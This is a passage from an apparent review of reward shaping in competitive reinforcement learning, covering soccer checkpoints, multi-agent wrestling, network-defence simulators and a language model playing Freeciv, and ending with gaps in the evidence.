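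The bonuses could also interfere with each other. Against the hard attacker, the PPO defender scored worse with both bonuses than with either alone, because it chased the attacker out of bounds. Weighting the edge penalty about twice as heavily as the bonus for closing in could fix this, but the DQN defender needed a ratio of about eight to one.

Shaping did help defenders that trained against one attacker and then the other. Without it, the defender's score against the first attacker fell as it learned to face the second. With doubled bonuses for closing in and avoiding the edge, the defender learned to face the second attacker without forgetting how to face the first, regardless of which attacker came first.

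### Goals and checkpoints in soccer

*Google Research Football* simulates full matches between teams of 11. The learner controls one player at a time, usually the one with the ball, while a simple program moves the rest of the team. Another program controls the opposing team, and its reaction time sets the difficulty.

The scoring reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The checkpoint reward adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each of ten regions, arranged by distance from the opponent's goal. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it has not yet collected. A team that scores from long range after reaching three regions therefore gets 0.3 + 1 + 0.7 = 2, the same as a team that reaches all ten before scoring.

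With this design, the agent cannot collect the same checkpoint twice and has no reason to pass up a long shot. Ignoring discounting, the bonus adds 1 to the return from every match in which the team scores, so it cannot change which of those matches the agent prefers. It can still mislead the agent when the team does not score, because reaching all ten regions and conceding a goal earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a goalless draw in which the team reaches none of them.

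Kurach and colleagues trained three algorithms with each reward and measured goal difference, averaged over five random seeds. On the medium setting, two of the algorithms beat the bot after 500 million steps, but only barely when trained with the scoring reward. On the hard setting, goal difference was positive only with the checkpoint reward and 500 million steps of training. The checkpoint reward helped the two algorithms that adjust a policy directly much more than the one based on Q-learning, which did about equally well with both rewards.

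The bot was the same in training and testing, so these results do not show whether checkpoints make a team predictable. If they do, an opponent could concede the outer regions and defend the last one. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines the same two rewards, in a short attacking scenario with two defenders moved in front of the goal.

### Two wrestlers against one

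TripleSumo pits two four-legged wrestlers, Ant and Bug, against a stronger one called Spider. Wang and colleagues trained Ant and Spider first, then trained Bug to join their match. Bug earns rewards when it or Ant moves towards Spider and when Spider moves away, and loses reward when they move the opposite way. It also receives a constant penalty meant to discourage standing still. At the end of the match, Bug receives 500 if its team wins or −400 if its team loses.

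The researchers reported results separately, scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and an unfinished match as 0. Over 20,000 test matches, the running average stayed between 0.15 and 0.47, so the team won more often than it lost. With no unfinished matches, these averages would mean win rates of about 58 to 74 per cent.

The constant penalty kept Bug's average total reward below zero throughout training, even when the team was winning more often than losing, so the reward alone could have suggested that training had failed. Wang and colleagues did not train a version rewarded only for the result, so the experiment does not show whether the movement rewards helped. The team also faced the same Spider in testing as in training.

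### Defending a network

A network defender can never win for good, because an attack can always resume. Designers therefore tend to penalise each compromised machine and each defensive action, such as restoring a machine. Bates and colleagues compared these dense rewards with simpler ones in two simulators. Yawning Titan simulates a line of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE simulates a small company network of 13. The attacker follows a script in both.

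They judged every agent by how many machines were compromised at the worst point in each step, whatever reward it had trained on. This catches a machine that the attacker takes over and the defender restores within the same step. The researchers trained 25 agents with each reward in each setting. The PPO agents had these averages, where lower is better:

| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
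|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| 1 if clean, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| The usual dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst outcome is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is damage to the main operational server. The definition of "clean" is slightly looser in MiniCAGE, where the network can count as clean even if the attacker has a foothold among the ordinary users' machines.

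The reward for a clean network clearly did better in Yawning Titan. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on it found the best possible policy, while no agent trained on either dense reward did. Penalizing only the worst outcome worked badly because the penalty disappears as the defender improves, leaving it nothing to learn from.

In MiniCAGE, the clean-network reward had a small advantage, but the usual dense reward had better worst cases. Agents trained with the dense reward let the attacker damage the operational server 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for the clean-network reward. However, they let the attacker gain high-level access to operational machines 8.12 times per episode, compared with 0.33. Bates and colleagues consider the clean-network policy better aligned with security, though a company that cared mainly about the operational server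 might prefer the dense-reward policy.

Their "sparse" reward is also much easier to find than a win in capture the flag, because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network and an agent can earn the reward on many steps. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that sparse rewards are always better.

An earlier experiment, in *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), tested the same reward when it was rare. The attacker sometimes moved after the defender and attacked on 90 per cent of steps. Without decoys to stop those attacks, the network could be clean at the end of only about one step in ten. With 10 machines, agents trained on the clean-network reward averaged 3.91 compromised machines, while agents penalised for each compromised machine averaged 1.76. When the defender could place decoys, the clean-network reward became easy to earn again, and agents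 trained on it kept every network of up to 20 machines completely clean. Agents trained on the dense per-machine penalty did not achieve this at any network size.

### A language model playing Freeciv

Freeciv is a strategy game in which players build civilisations over hundreds of turns while the game displays a running score. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play against three built-in bots and compared intermediate rewards with a reward for the final score.

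A player who invests in growth may fall behind on score before pulling ahead, so the running score, though the obvious intermediate reward, can be a poor guide to the final result. The researchers compared pairs of positions and counted how often the one with the higher current score led to the worse result. In Freeciv this happened in 26 per cent of pairs under the default rules. The rate was highest in the first tenth of the game, at 55 per cent, and was 8 per cent in the last tenth.

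They then trained a second language model, the judge, to predict which of two positions would end with the higher score. Its training data came from the agent's own games and from saved positions that bots had played to the end. On new pairs in which the position with the higher running score ended with the lower final score, the judge chose correctly 77.5 per cent of the time. Leading general-purpose models chose correctly 26 to 34 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, apparently because they too relied on the running score.

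The program turns these choices into a reward by comparing the current position with reference positions that have known final scores. If the judge gives the current position an average 70 per cent chance of beating them, its potential is the 70th percentile of their final scores. The agent learns from changes in this potential as well as from the final score.

The learning rule gives a change in potential *k* steps later a weight of 0.9ᵏ. If the weights were equal, the changes would add up to the final score minus the current potential. The unequal weights let the agent learn sooner from a promising move, but a mistake by the judge can also push it in the wrong direction.

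When training started with 80 turns left, the judge's reward improved the agent's final score by 8.94 points. The final score alone was the next best reward, with a gain of about 5 points, so the running score did worse than no intermediate reward. For full games of 120 turns, the best results came from starting each game with the running score or the final score as the reward and shifting to the judge's reward as the game went on.

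This result supports sub-goal rewards that have been checked against how games end. But Liu and colleagues measured final score instead of wins, and their judge learned what positions are worth when bots of a fixed difficulty play out the rest of the game. Against a player who attacks early, a position with many young cities might be worth much less.

### Gaps in the evidence

In six of the thirteen studies in the table of domains, the training opponent was a script or a frozen agent. All six tested the learner against the opponents it had trained against. Only Kliem and Dasgupta also tested it against an unfamiliar opponent, and scores fell sharply. Results against a familiar script may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would do against other opponents.

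Tests against people are more demanding but rarely compare different rewards. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played the public as finished agents. The comparisons of their rewards used smaller versions of the agents playing against other programs, so they do not show whether sub-goal rewards made the agents easier or harder for people to exploit.

Few projects repeat their training often enough to see rare failures. OpenAI Five was trained in a single ten-month run, Bajaj and colleagues used three random seeds in PyFlags, Straka and colleagues used four pairs of agents in Generals.io, and Kurach and colleagues used five seeds in soccer. The network experiments used 25 runs. With 50 machines, decoys and the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 agents trained on the clean-network reward kept the network completely clean. The average across all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two must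 have averaged 17. Three runs picked at random from those 25 would have missed both failures 77 per cent of the time.

Only the drone study tested its agents against opponents in the physical world, and only in a handful of races. The lack of physical tests hardly matters for Dota 2 or StarCraft, where the game is the real task, but it matters more for marine robots and network defence. Bates and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt and do not take turns. Their measure also relies on the simulator's record of which machines the attacker controls, a record that someone defending a real network would not have.
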